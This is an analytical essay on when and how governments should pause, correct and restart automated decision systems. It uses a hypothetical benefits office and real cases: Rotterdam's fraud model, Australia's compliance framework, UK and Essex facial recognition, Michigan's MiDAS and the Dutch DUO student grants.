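Stopping a system harms people too. In the example above, a four-week shutdown would prevent 160 extra wrongful decisions but leave 5,440 claims in a queue. The shutdown may do more harm than good, even though a wrongful refusal can cost someone months of income and a delay may cost them only weeks of it. Holding only the refusals can prevent many of the same mistakes without a growing queue, so the harm from a shutdown is usually a reason to choose a narrower pause. It is a stronger reason not to pause at all when a system finds people who need help and nobody can do the same work by hand, as may be true of the US programme that looks for veterans at high risk of suicide. In that case the agency should keep the system running while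 it corrects the fault, and have staff look for the people the system misses.

Trading halts provide some evidence on whether interrupting a system makes matters worse. The US market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group, formed by exchanges and trading firms, concluded that it had worked as intended. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, is more useful because it compared trading data. Immediately after the markets reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but the halts increased purchases of the hardest-hit shares and seem to have had a stabilising effect overall. Trading halts are a limited guide to pausing government systems, because an investor can wait 15 minutes more easily than a claimant can wait a month for rent money.

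Frequent false alarms make staff pay less attention to alarms. A department with 50 systems, each with one chart that gives a false alarm every three years, would have about 17 false alarms a year. If each system also had a real fault every three years, about half of the alarms would be real, and staff would have good reason to take each one seriously. If the department instead put ten charts on every system and each gave a false alarm once a year, it would have 500 false alarms a year, and only about 3 percent of all alarms would be real. The department should therefore let only a few measurements oblige an official to consider a pause, and use the others to decide where to look. After a false alarm it can adjust the trigger, as the exchanges did, but it should record who changed it and why. Otherwise, managers could gradually raise the trigger level until nothing sets off the alarm.

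Officials also risk more blame for pausing a system than for leaving it running. A pause soon creates a visible queue, and everyone knows who ordered the pause. If the official does nothing, the harm falls on scattered people who may never learn that software was at fault. Clear triggers help because the official can point to a rule. The office can also make a hold on refusals the default, starting three working days after a trigger fires unless the official signs a written reason to continue. The record then shows who decided to continue, as it would for a pause. An official who pauses a system that was working properly may still face an angry minister, so the office should say publicly beforehand how many false alarms it expects.

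The same default should apply when monitoring fails. If the logs stop arriving, or staff make fewer than half of the planned checks for four weeks, the office no longer knows how long it would take to detect a fault, and there is no upper limit on the number of people who could be harmed before the system is stopped. Holding refusals until the checks resume would set a limit. A budget cut to the monitoring team could then disrupt a service whose model works well. This is a real drawback, but the risk of disruption would make managers consider the checks before cutting them, and the four-week allowance means that a few absences would not cause a pause.

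Expiry dates deal with systems that continue only because nobody reconsiders them. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggested a "sunset clause" for public-sector systems that make decisions about people. The public body would evaluate a system after perhaps three years, and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great. Three years may be a suitable interval for deciding whether a system is worth having, but it is far too long to limit the harm from a fault. In that time, the payroll error would cause more than 17,000 additional people to be wrongly refused.

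OMB's rules for waivers are a better template for permission to keep a system running. Waivers require yearly certification, and the chief AI officer must also reassess a waiver if conditions change significantly and can revoke it at any time. If the benefits office treated its model the same way, permission would lapse unless the accountable official renewed it, and a lapse would put refusals on hold.

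Renewal can become a formality, especially if one official must sign for 50 systems in the same week. The office could spread the dates over the year and require a recent verified error rate on each form. The form should also give the result of the last rehearsal, because an official who knows the clerks could not cope with even a hold on refusals will probably renew the permission whatever the error rate.

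## What happened when governments stopped a system

The benefits office could hold its refusals on the same day an alarm was raised. Officials who stopped real systems in Rotterdam, Australia and Essex in England took between eight days and several months to act on a warning. UK police chiefs tightened a national facial recognition system after a test found bias, but reversed the change the next month.

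### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine learning model built by the consulting firm Accenture to look for welfare fraud. The city trained it on 12,707 past investigations and used it to score roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate (PS News, 2023). The city took over the model's development in 2018.

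The city's own audit body gave the warning in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report dated 14 April 2021. Tweede Kamer (2021), a set of questions from the Dutch parliament, cites the report's finding that the city was not properly controlling risks to transparency, responsibility and fairness. Welfare recipients could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and some of its data risked producing biased results. Within days, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten wrote to the city council (*Brief FNV en Platform over Gekleurde Technologie*, 2021), asking it to stop the profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful.

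The city suspended the model later in 2021, at most eight and a half months after the audit. It accepted all the auditors' recommendations, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* page. The city's plan of 26 July 2021 provided for an algorithm expert and an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). These changes could improve future systems but could not establish whether the old model had treated people unfairly.

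Rotterdam agreed to share the outline of its algorithm with reporters and mistakenly included the training data as well, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later reconstructed the model and tested it. In their story on the Pulitzer Center site, they reported that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The model used age, sex and marital status, along with aspects of people's behaviour.

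Lighthouse Reports (2023) quotes the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell describing the model as essentially "random guessing". If she is right, the city lost little by switching it off, because investigators could have done about as well by drawing names at random. Random selection would also have spread needless investigations more evenly.

Rotterdam was right to stop without waiting for proof of discrimination. But the city had the model and the data, so it could have run the journalists' tests itself during the suspension. The journalists published their findings in March 2023, almost two years after the audit. The people the model had ranked as high risk included Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly.

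The council later asked the auditors to look at the city's algorithms again. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* describes the second report as critical but considerably milder than the first.

### Australia's penalties for job seekers

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who do not complete required tasks, such as looking for work. It applies fixed rules automatically and does not use machine learning. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it with Services Australia, which pays the benefits.

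After Robodebt, parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. The change took effect in 2022, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that 964 people had lost their income support this way between April 2022 and July 2024. An error alert would not have caught the problem, because the software was not broken. The department needed someone to compare the system's rules with the new law.

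Advocacy groups had repeatedly warned about the risks of automating these decisions. In March 2024 the department received draft legal advice that it might be acting unlawfully, but its head did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman concluded that the department should have acted without delay in March but had instead chosen to "pass the risk" to job seekers, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*.

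The system was unlawfully cancelling the payments of about 36 people a month on average. At that rate, between 110 and 140 people lost their income while the department waited. The advice was only a draft, and a department may reasonably want a final version before it changes a national system, but it could have paused the cancellations in the meantime at the cost of paying a few dozen extra people each month.

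The pause covered one type of cancellation, and the rest of the framework kept running. It needed almost no fallback, because people stayed on their benefits. But the system automatically cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the pause began. A pause of this kind is easy to monitor because there should be no automatic cancellations, so a daily count would have revealed the first one.

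DEWR told the Ombudsman about the problem on 4 December 2024, five months after the pause. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in February 2025, and in March the department paused further parts of the framework. In its August report, the Ombudsman found that the cancellations had been unlawful and that the agencies had not kept their systems in line with the law (Austaxpolicy, *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*).

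Restarting took far longer than stopping. DEWR resumed two elements on 26 October 2026, almost 28 months after the first pause, and expects to resume the rest in early 2027, according to its *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework* page. In mid-2026 the department's new head told a Senate committee that the remaining elements were more complex to return to lawful administration, Shepparton News reported.

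When Parliament changed the law in 2022, it also required a set of safeguards for technology in these decisions, called the Digital Protections Framework. In September 2026 the department was still consulting the public on a draft.

### The Deloitte review

On 23 December 2024, less than three weeks after telling the Ombudsman, DEWR hired Deloitte to carry out an independent assurance review. The scope included an in-depth review of the system's code structure, according to a letter from Australia's Department of Finance.

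Deloitte compared the system with operational policy and business rules, according to DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). This could reveal where the software did not follow those rules, but not whether the rules were lawful, which was the problem behind the 964 cancellations. The department relied on a separate legal review to assess lawfulness. Someone still had to combine the two reviews, because an engineer might approve code that followed an unlawful rule and a lawyer might approve a rule that the code did not follow.

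Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, found widespread problems, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. In August the academic Christopher Rudge pointed out that the report contained errors, including references to works that did not exist. When a journalist asked about the errors, DEWR called the allegations serious and told Deloitte to respond by the end of the day.

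Deloitte admitted using generative AI to produce the report. It agreed to repay the final instalment of the A$439,000 contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

DEWR published a corrected version on 26 September and described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. But Deloitte had also made errors in summarising the Amato case, one of the two lawsuits that led to the end of income averaging under Robodebt, according to the corrected report as quoted by Region. Those errors matter more than the faulty footnotes because Amato is a central precedent for a report about unlawful automation in the welfare system.

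Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says that the corrections do not affect the findings or recommendations. This is plausible, because an invented reference does not change what an engineer found in the code. However, readers now know that nobody had checked every reference, so they have less reason to trust the parts they cannot check. DEWR could have restored some of that trust by asking another firm to repeat a sample of the code tests.

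Rudge could find the errors because DEWR had published the report. The department had accepted and paid for most of the work without noticing the errors. A client that commissions assurance should at least open the cited sources before it relies on the report.

### Police database searches

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, gives each possible match a similarity score and returns those above a threshold.

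The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software on a database of about 180,000 photographs. Some searches were for people in the database, and others were for people who were not in it, so any match for them would be wrong.

| Ethnic group | Searches that returned a wrong person, threshold 0.8 | Searches that found the right person, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
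| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of wrong results was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. At 0.9, the software returned no wrong people, but it missed about 8 percent of the people in the database. Raising the threshold removed the disparity in false matches but also lost some correct ones, and a smaller disparity remained in who was found.

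The real system probably makes more mistakes than the test suggests. The police database is about 100 times larger than the one used in the test, which gives the software far more chances to find a similar-looking stranger. The test pictures were also generally good, while police often use footage from security cameras. The risk is mostly to people whose photographs are in the database, who could become suspects because they resemble someone else.

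Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for a match. They reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000.

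The forces' complaint deserved an answer because a missed match could leave a violent offender free. But the fall in results does not show how many useful leads they lost. A threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8 percent of correct matches in the laboratory test. A fall of three quarters suggests that many of the lost results were wrong, that real pictures are much worse than the test pictures, or both. The police could have found out by having officers check a few hundred of the lost matches without seeing the scores, and then chosen a threshold.

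The Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the threshold now in use. It is probably below 0.9, because the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in more than 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. Officials knew of the bias for more than a year before they told the data protection regulator, the ICO. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* of 5 December 2025, the ICO complained that it had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

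The Home Office's main defence was that the software does not make decisions. A trained operator and an investigator must both look at each match, and the police must seek other evidence before acting. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches, and bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run without significant bias.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators had not known that a match was only intelligence, and that a few had relied too heavily on matches. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story. Human checks probably prevent many mistakes, but these findings are a good reason not to rely on such checks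 in place of a safer threshold.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. That is weak evidence of safety if nobody was looking for people whom police had questioned and released. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) has since announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

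An earlier pause also did not cover database searches. Police paused live facial recognition for nearly two years after the Bridges court ruling. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that searches of the national database meanwhile rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the algorithm. Officials who pause one system should also check whether staff are using a similar one more often.

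### Live facial recognition in Essex

Live facial recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Essex Police began using it from vans in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. In October an officer approached the wrong person because someone had uploaded a thumbnail picture to the watchlist. Corsight changed the software to reject such pictures.

The change did not work reliably. On 18 August 2025 the system accepted another picture that it should have rejected, and again matched the wrong person. Two more false matches followed on 23 and 26 August, both with better pictures. The force paused deployments on 26 August, according to the chronology in *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026). If this account is complete, Essex acted within eight days of the first of these errors.

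Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a different reason. It says the force paused after receiving a University of Cambridge study, while it waited for a second study by the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge team had run its test in February 2025, six months before the pause. Both reasons may be true, since the equality assessment mentions each. A short signed note on the day of the pause would have recorded what the force knew and why it acted.

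The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It correctly identified Black people more often than white people, by about ten percentage points, so a wanted Black person would be more likely to be caught. The laboratory also found that the system recognised Black men best, but the differences were not statistically significant at the threshold Essex used.

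Essex told the public that neither study had found a disparity in false matches, which affect innocent people. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4 percent of the time. Six errors are too few to establish whether there is a disparity, but they are a reason to test further.

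Essex Police could not resolve the disagreement from its own deployments. If a person does not match the watchlist, the force deletes their image within 0.4 seconds, which protects their privacy but means that it cannot tell whom the system missed. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) discussed this problem with the police in November, and at a follow-up discussion it advised the force to use both studies, ask the two teams to explain their different results, and plan regular tests.

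The force resumed deployments in April 2026 at the same threshold as before. It had raised the minimum picture quality, and Corsight said it had reduced the disparity in the algorithm. Both studies predate the pause, so if the algorithm changed during the pause, neither fully describes the version now in use.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's results from the first 22 deployments after the restart. The system scanned 353,000 faces without a recorded false match. Before the pause, Essex had recorded four false matches in about 2.6 million scans. At that rate, the force would have had a 58 percent chance of seeing none in 353,000, so this result does not show that the repairs worked.

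The public learned of the pause in March 2026, almost seven months after it began, when the data protection regulator published its audit of the force. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* notes that campaigners had criticised the force's equality assessment in May 2025, partly because it relied on tests of other companies' software. If the force had announced the pause in August, campaigners and anyone police had wrongly stopped could have contributed evidence during its investigation.

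### What the cases can show

Rotterdam, the Australian department and Essex each stopped a system they could easily do without. Rotterdam lost one way of choosing people to investigate. The Australian department kept paying people it would otherwise have cut off, and Essex officers had worked without live facial recognition until a year earlier. The national database search, which police use about 25,000 times a month, stayed on. Four cases are too few to prove that it stayed on because police depended on it, but that explanation fits the forces' complaints about lost leads.

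Outside pressure or a commissioned study played a part in every case. Essex is the only case in which routine error counts may have prompted the stop, and that stop was also the fastest. But counting errors does not by itself make officials act. New York kept its MyCity chatbot running for about 22 months after the first reports that it gave illegal advice, and Robodebt continued for about five years after its first legal warning.

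A government can also stop using a system for reasons unrelated to measured harm. In 2026, for example, US agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the government later followed the order with a discount agreement. An order like this tests how easily agencies can leave a supplier and come back, but not whether they would notice a model refusing valid claims.

Audits, official investigations, journalists or campaigners made these cases public. An agency that notices a bad update, restores the old version and corrects the affected decisions within a week may never publish anything. Such successful pauses are missing here, so the delays below may be longer than usual. Systems whose faults nobody has noticed are also missing, and their delays are longer still. Readers therefore cannot infer an average delay or a success rate from these cases. Governments could provide both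 if they kept a public log of every pause, including short ones and false alarms.

| System | Time in use or at fault before the warning | Warning to stop | Warning to public disclosure | Stop to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model | About 4 years in use | At most 8½ months | A day or so, because the auditors published their report | No restart reported by March 2023 |
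| Australia's automatic payment cancellations | About 23 months at fault | 3 to 4 months after the draft legal advice | At most 11 months | Almost 28 months until the first elements of the framework resumed |
| UK police database searches | About 3 years since the 2021 upgrade | No stop, but a higher threshold within weeks | About 15 months | Police chiefs reversed the higher threshold the following month |
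| Live facial recognition in Essex | About 1 year in use | 8 days after the August false match, or about 6 months after the Cambridge test | About 7 months after the August false match | 7 to 8 months |

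## Correcting past decisions and restarting a system

A pause protects only the people whose claims the benefits office has not yet decided. Suppose the payroll fault ran for three months before the office put refusals on hold. By then the model would have wrongly refused 1,920 people, and the hold would not get any of them paid.

### From a stopped model to a corrected decision

The office first has to work out which decisions the fault affected. Staff should be able to use the logs to find the first day on which recorded pay doubled, and count from then, because the alarm came weeks after the fault began. If an update had caused the fault, they would search by model version instead. They should also recheck some claims decided just before the apparent start, and extend the period if they find the same mistake.

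The office then lists every claim from that period with wages from the payroll company, which comes to 2,400 claims at 800 a month. The list has to include claims that a clerk approved or refused personally, because the clerk saw the same doubled pay. Deciding them again from payslips takes 4,800 hours at two hours each, or a month's work for about 35 clerks. Rechecking all 7,320 refusals from the three months would take three times as long, though it would also catch the 480 or so mistakes that the model would have made without the fault.

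In the meantime, the office suspends any debt, penalty or sanction based on a listed decision. Clerks decide each claim again without seeing the old score. The office then writes to everyone whose result changes, explains what went wrong and pays the arrears without requiring an application. Finally, it records the cause, the dates, the model version and the number of people affected, so that an auditor can check whether the list was complete.

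### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan went through most of these steps, but slowly and in a different order. On 1 October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud. MiDAS used fixed rules, not machine learning. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the system worked. One contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

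MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the software spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. As in Robodebt, people could therefore appear to have earned money in weeks when they had no work.

MiDAS flagged the mismatch and sent a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, and it treated failure to reply as intentional fraud. It also found fraud if someone ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for believing they were entitled to benefits, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. Staff handled some of the steps, but they could use the same decision rules.

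Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency either posted it to their online accounts and sent a generic email that did not mention fraud, or mailed it to old addresses, including some from which earlier letters had been returned. MiDAS also searched six years of past claims, so the accused included people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, plus interest. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the software issued a payment demand and could then start taking tax refunds and wages.

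An appeal did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, and declared its findings void three months later.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued, but it kept collecting on earlier findings. It took money from another claimant's wages until July 2016 and did not reconsider her case until that October. Its letter about the new decision came back as undeliverable. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, but the agency had collected the money before rechecking whether she owed it.

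In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that the state had broken federal law, partly by deciding that people had lied without having staff assess their intent. The agency re-examined all the fraud findings from the period that people had not appealed. The results appear in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
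|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent for MiDAS comes from the first 20,000 or so computer-only cases that staff reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). The final rate was 85 percent. If the state had reviewed only the computer's own findings, it would not have corrected the 9,900 wrong findings in the second row.

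A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The state said that in most of these cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so they should never have faced the penalty. The State of Michigan's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers some of the cases in which staff had been involved. Averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals there. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so missing evidence counted against the state.

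The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). By February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million but was still looking for about 500 people who were owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

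### The lawsuits and the settlement

The claimants who sued in April 2015 wanted changes in practice, not money. They settled in February 2017, a year and a half after the agency had turned off the automatic fraud findings. The agency agreed to stop collecting from everyone with a fraud finding from the period, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017).

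In another federal case, claimants sought damages from officials and contractors. The judge saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS had denied people basic procedural rights, but refused to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone because some people had received no notice, others had received a confusing one, and only some had suffered from averaged wages. The last four claimants settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Differences between claimants are less of an obstacle to an agency, which holds all the files and can sort them by type of error.

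Bauserman's own lawsuit, in the state courts, produced the main payment. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court excluded everyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015, because they had sued too late. In 2022 it ruled that the state could owe damages for violating its constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began finding fraud, and payments were due before April.

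MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that only 3,206 of the 8,205 people eligible for the settlement filed claims. After legal fees of about $6.6 million and other costs, the claimants shared $13.2 million, and each was due to receive more than the state had seized. The other 4,999 were due nothing from the fund. The mediator had detailed records of how much the state had seized and refunded, according to the State of Michigan (2022). The parties could probably have used these records to pay a basic amount to everyone they could find, and asked for forms only from people claiming extra for hardship such as an eviction.

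### Individual appeals or a review of every case

People appealed only 7 percent (4,955) of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings in Michigan. If the state had relied on appeals, about 44,000 findings that it later reversed would have stood. Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

Relying on appeals takes less time in total than re-examining claims, because so few people appeal, but it takes more time for each decision corrected. In the benefits office's case, about 300 people would appeal against refusals from the three months of the fault, and 192 would win. If each appeal took ten hours of staff and tribunal time, the total would be 3,000 hours, or about 16 for each corrected decision. Re-examining the 2,400 listed claims takes 4,800 hours but corrects at least 1,440 decisions, at a little over three hours each. The extra work takes clerks away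 from new claimants, so the office should start with people who have lost their whole income.

In a case about student grants, the Netherlands chose to reverse every decision. From 2012 its student finance agency, DUO, used a simple points score, not machine learning, to help select students who might be living with their parents while claiming the higher grant for those who had moved out. Staff then chose whom to visit at home. Students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, and staff were six times as likely to pick them for a visit. DUO had lost only a quarter of the court cases, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

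In November 2024 the government decided to cancel all the fines and repayment demands, which affected about 10,000 students. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, explains why. The discriminatory selection had made the evidence from the home visits unlawful, and nobody could establish where a student had lived years earlier. Waiting for students to sue would have prolonged their uncertainty, and the minister expected automatic reversal to be cheaper to run. The minister accepted that some students who had cheated would get their money back.

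That is a drawback, but the only alternative was to keep penalties that the minister expected courts to overturn. Cancelling everything makes sense when a fault undermines every decision. Michigan's reviewers did this when they overturned every finding based only on an unanswered questionnaire. The payroll fault is different because some of the 2,400 claims were invalid regardless of the wage data, and clerks can still find the right answers.

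Even automatic correction can be slow. DUO began repaying the students in September 2025 and should finish in 2028. Its letter to them that April did not mention discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* (2025), although the discrimination mattered for any claim for damages. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) adds a damages scheme that will run until 2030. Students who lost money can take €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment, and those who only had a visit are offered €500. About half of the scheme's €80 million will go on running it. DUO will handle the claims itself, although students questioned its objectivity, and the government will pay for independent legal help.

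### The records that make correction possible

| Record for each case | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Input, as the system received it | Finding everyone whose data had the same fault |
| Output, with the threshold that day | Seeing what the system recommended |
| Model version and settings | Limiting the search and rerunning the case |
| Reviewer's action, time and reason | Finding out whether a person checked the evidence |
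| Final decision, letters and payments | Working out what the office owes and to whom |

The MiDAS log showed the word "batch" beside each stage the software had completed and an employee's name beside the others. But people disagreed about what the log meant. The agency once estimated that about 15 percent of its findings might have been automatic, yet it later counted 64 percent of those it reviewed as decided by computer. An employee's name in a log proves little about their part in a decision unless the log also records what they looked at and changed.

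Without such records, the people harmed have to seek correction. DUO also ran pilots between 2009 and 2012 that included visits to as many as 4,000 students, about 1,000 of whom may have lost money. It has no accurate list of these students, so they must come forward themselves.

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for correcting past decisions. Michigan searched six years of claims for fraud, and the Dutch government reversed decisions up to 12 years old. A fair rule would keep the five records for as long as the office can reopen a claim or collect a debt, and until any appeal or review has ended. An office that can accuse someone over a six-year-old claim should still have the records that could clear them. Keeping so much personal data creates a privacy risk, which the office can reduce by restricting access and deleting everything else sooner.

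The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains when US federal agencies should treat AI materials as federal records, which they may destroy only under an approved schedule. Using an AI tool does not automatically create a record. That depends on what the agency does with the material, for example whether it relies on an output to make a decision or shares it with others. A risk score that an office saves and uses to refuse a claim would therefore probably count as a record.

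Much of what an investigator would need may not count as a record. The National Archives advises that an audit trail (a log of queries and results) does not become a record just because the AI system retains it. It becomes one if, for instance, the agency captures it for an investigation, but by then the supplier may have deleted it. Commercial models are not records unless the agency or its contractor has significantly modified them. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records once they have used them to create the next record. An official who used a chatbot to draft a refusal letter might keep the letter and lawfully delete the prompt, so nobody could later tell whether the chatbot or the official had introduced a mistake.

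The guidance does not require agencies to delete any of this. Under it, they should keep what they need to protect people's legal and financial rights, and they cannot assign the shortest retention period to material they need for legal or financial obligations. An agency should therefore make all five records part of the case file and copy them into its own system on the day of the decision. It also needs a contract that preserves the old model, because records law usually does not require this.

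### When to restart

Before it lets its model refuse claims again, the benefits office should know what caused the fault, not just that the errors have stopped. If the payroll company goes back to its old format, the error rate will fall, but the model will still count pay twice when another company makes the same change.

The supplier then has to show that its repair works on the claims that failed, using the clerks' new decisions as the right answers. The office should give the supplier half of these claims to work with and keep the rest for the test, so that the supplier cannot fit the repair to the answers. It should also test ordinary claims, because a crude repair could create a new fault. For example, software that deletes every wage entry resembling another would ignore some people's second jobs and approve claims that the office should refuse.

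Next, the repaired model scores new claims in shadow mode. Checkers work out the right answer for a random sample that includes 150 valid claims, which takes about 375 hours. Suppose the model passes if it would have wrongly refused six or fewer of the valid claims. A model that still wrongly refused 8 percent of valid claims would have about a 4 percent chance of passing, and one back at its normal 2 percent would have about a 97 percent chance.

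An independent reviewer should examine these results, with reasonable rather than limited assurance, before the accountable official signs. People with a reason to look for faults can also help. Michigan's 2017 settlement required the state to give the claimants who had sued it two years of reports on the review and on new fraud findings. The agency also had to keep using trained staff to review all potential fraud cases, get wage records it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection during appeals, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

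The office could restart the system with a tenth of its claims. For the first three months, it could check 200 decisions a week instead of 50 and lower the CUSUM alarm level from 4 to 3. It would then detect a doubling of the error rate from 2 to 4 percent in less than two weeks on average. It should expect about one false alarm during the three months and tell staff this beforehand.

Some systems should not be restarted. Michigan never restored automatic fraud findings, and better wage data would not have been enough to justify it, because fraud requires intent and MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding of the form. In the Dutch case, random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and level of education, two of the score's three factors, did not predict misuse well enough. DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023, and it was still designing a new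 process in April 2026. Random selection is a workable fallback that also measures how common misuse is, so any new score will have to find misuse more often than random checks do.

The benefits office should also withdraw its model if nobody can find the cause of the fault, or if the clerks do as well without it once the cost of proper monitoring is included. The official's pause order should set a date for deciding whether to restart or withdraw the model, so that the office does not pay for an idle system indefinitely or restart it simply because the backlog has grown. If the official withdraws the model, the office must still keep the records and have someone who can read them, because people may challenge the model's decisions for years.
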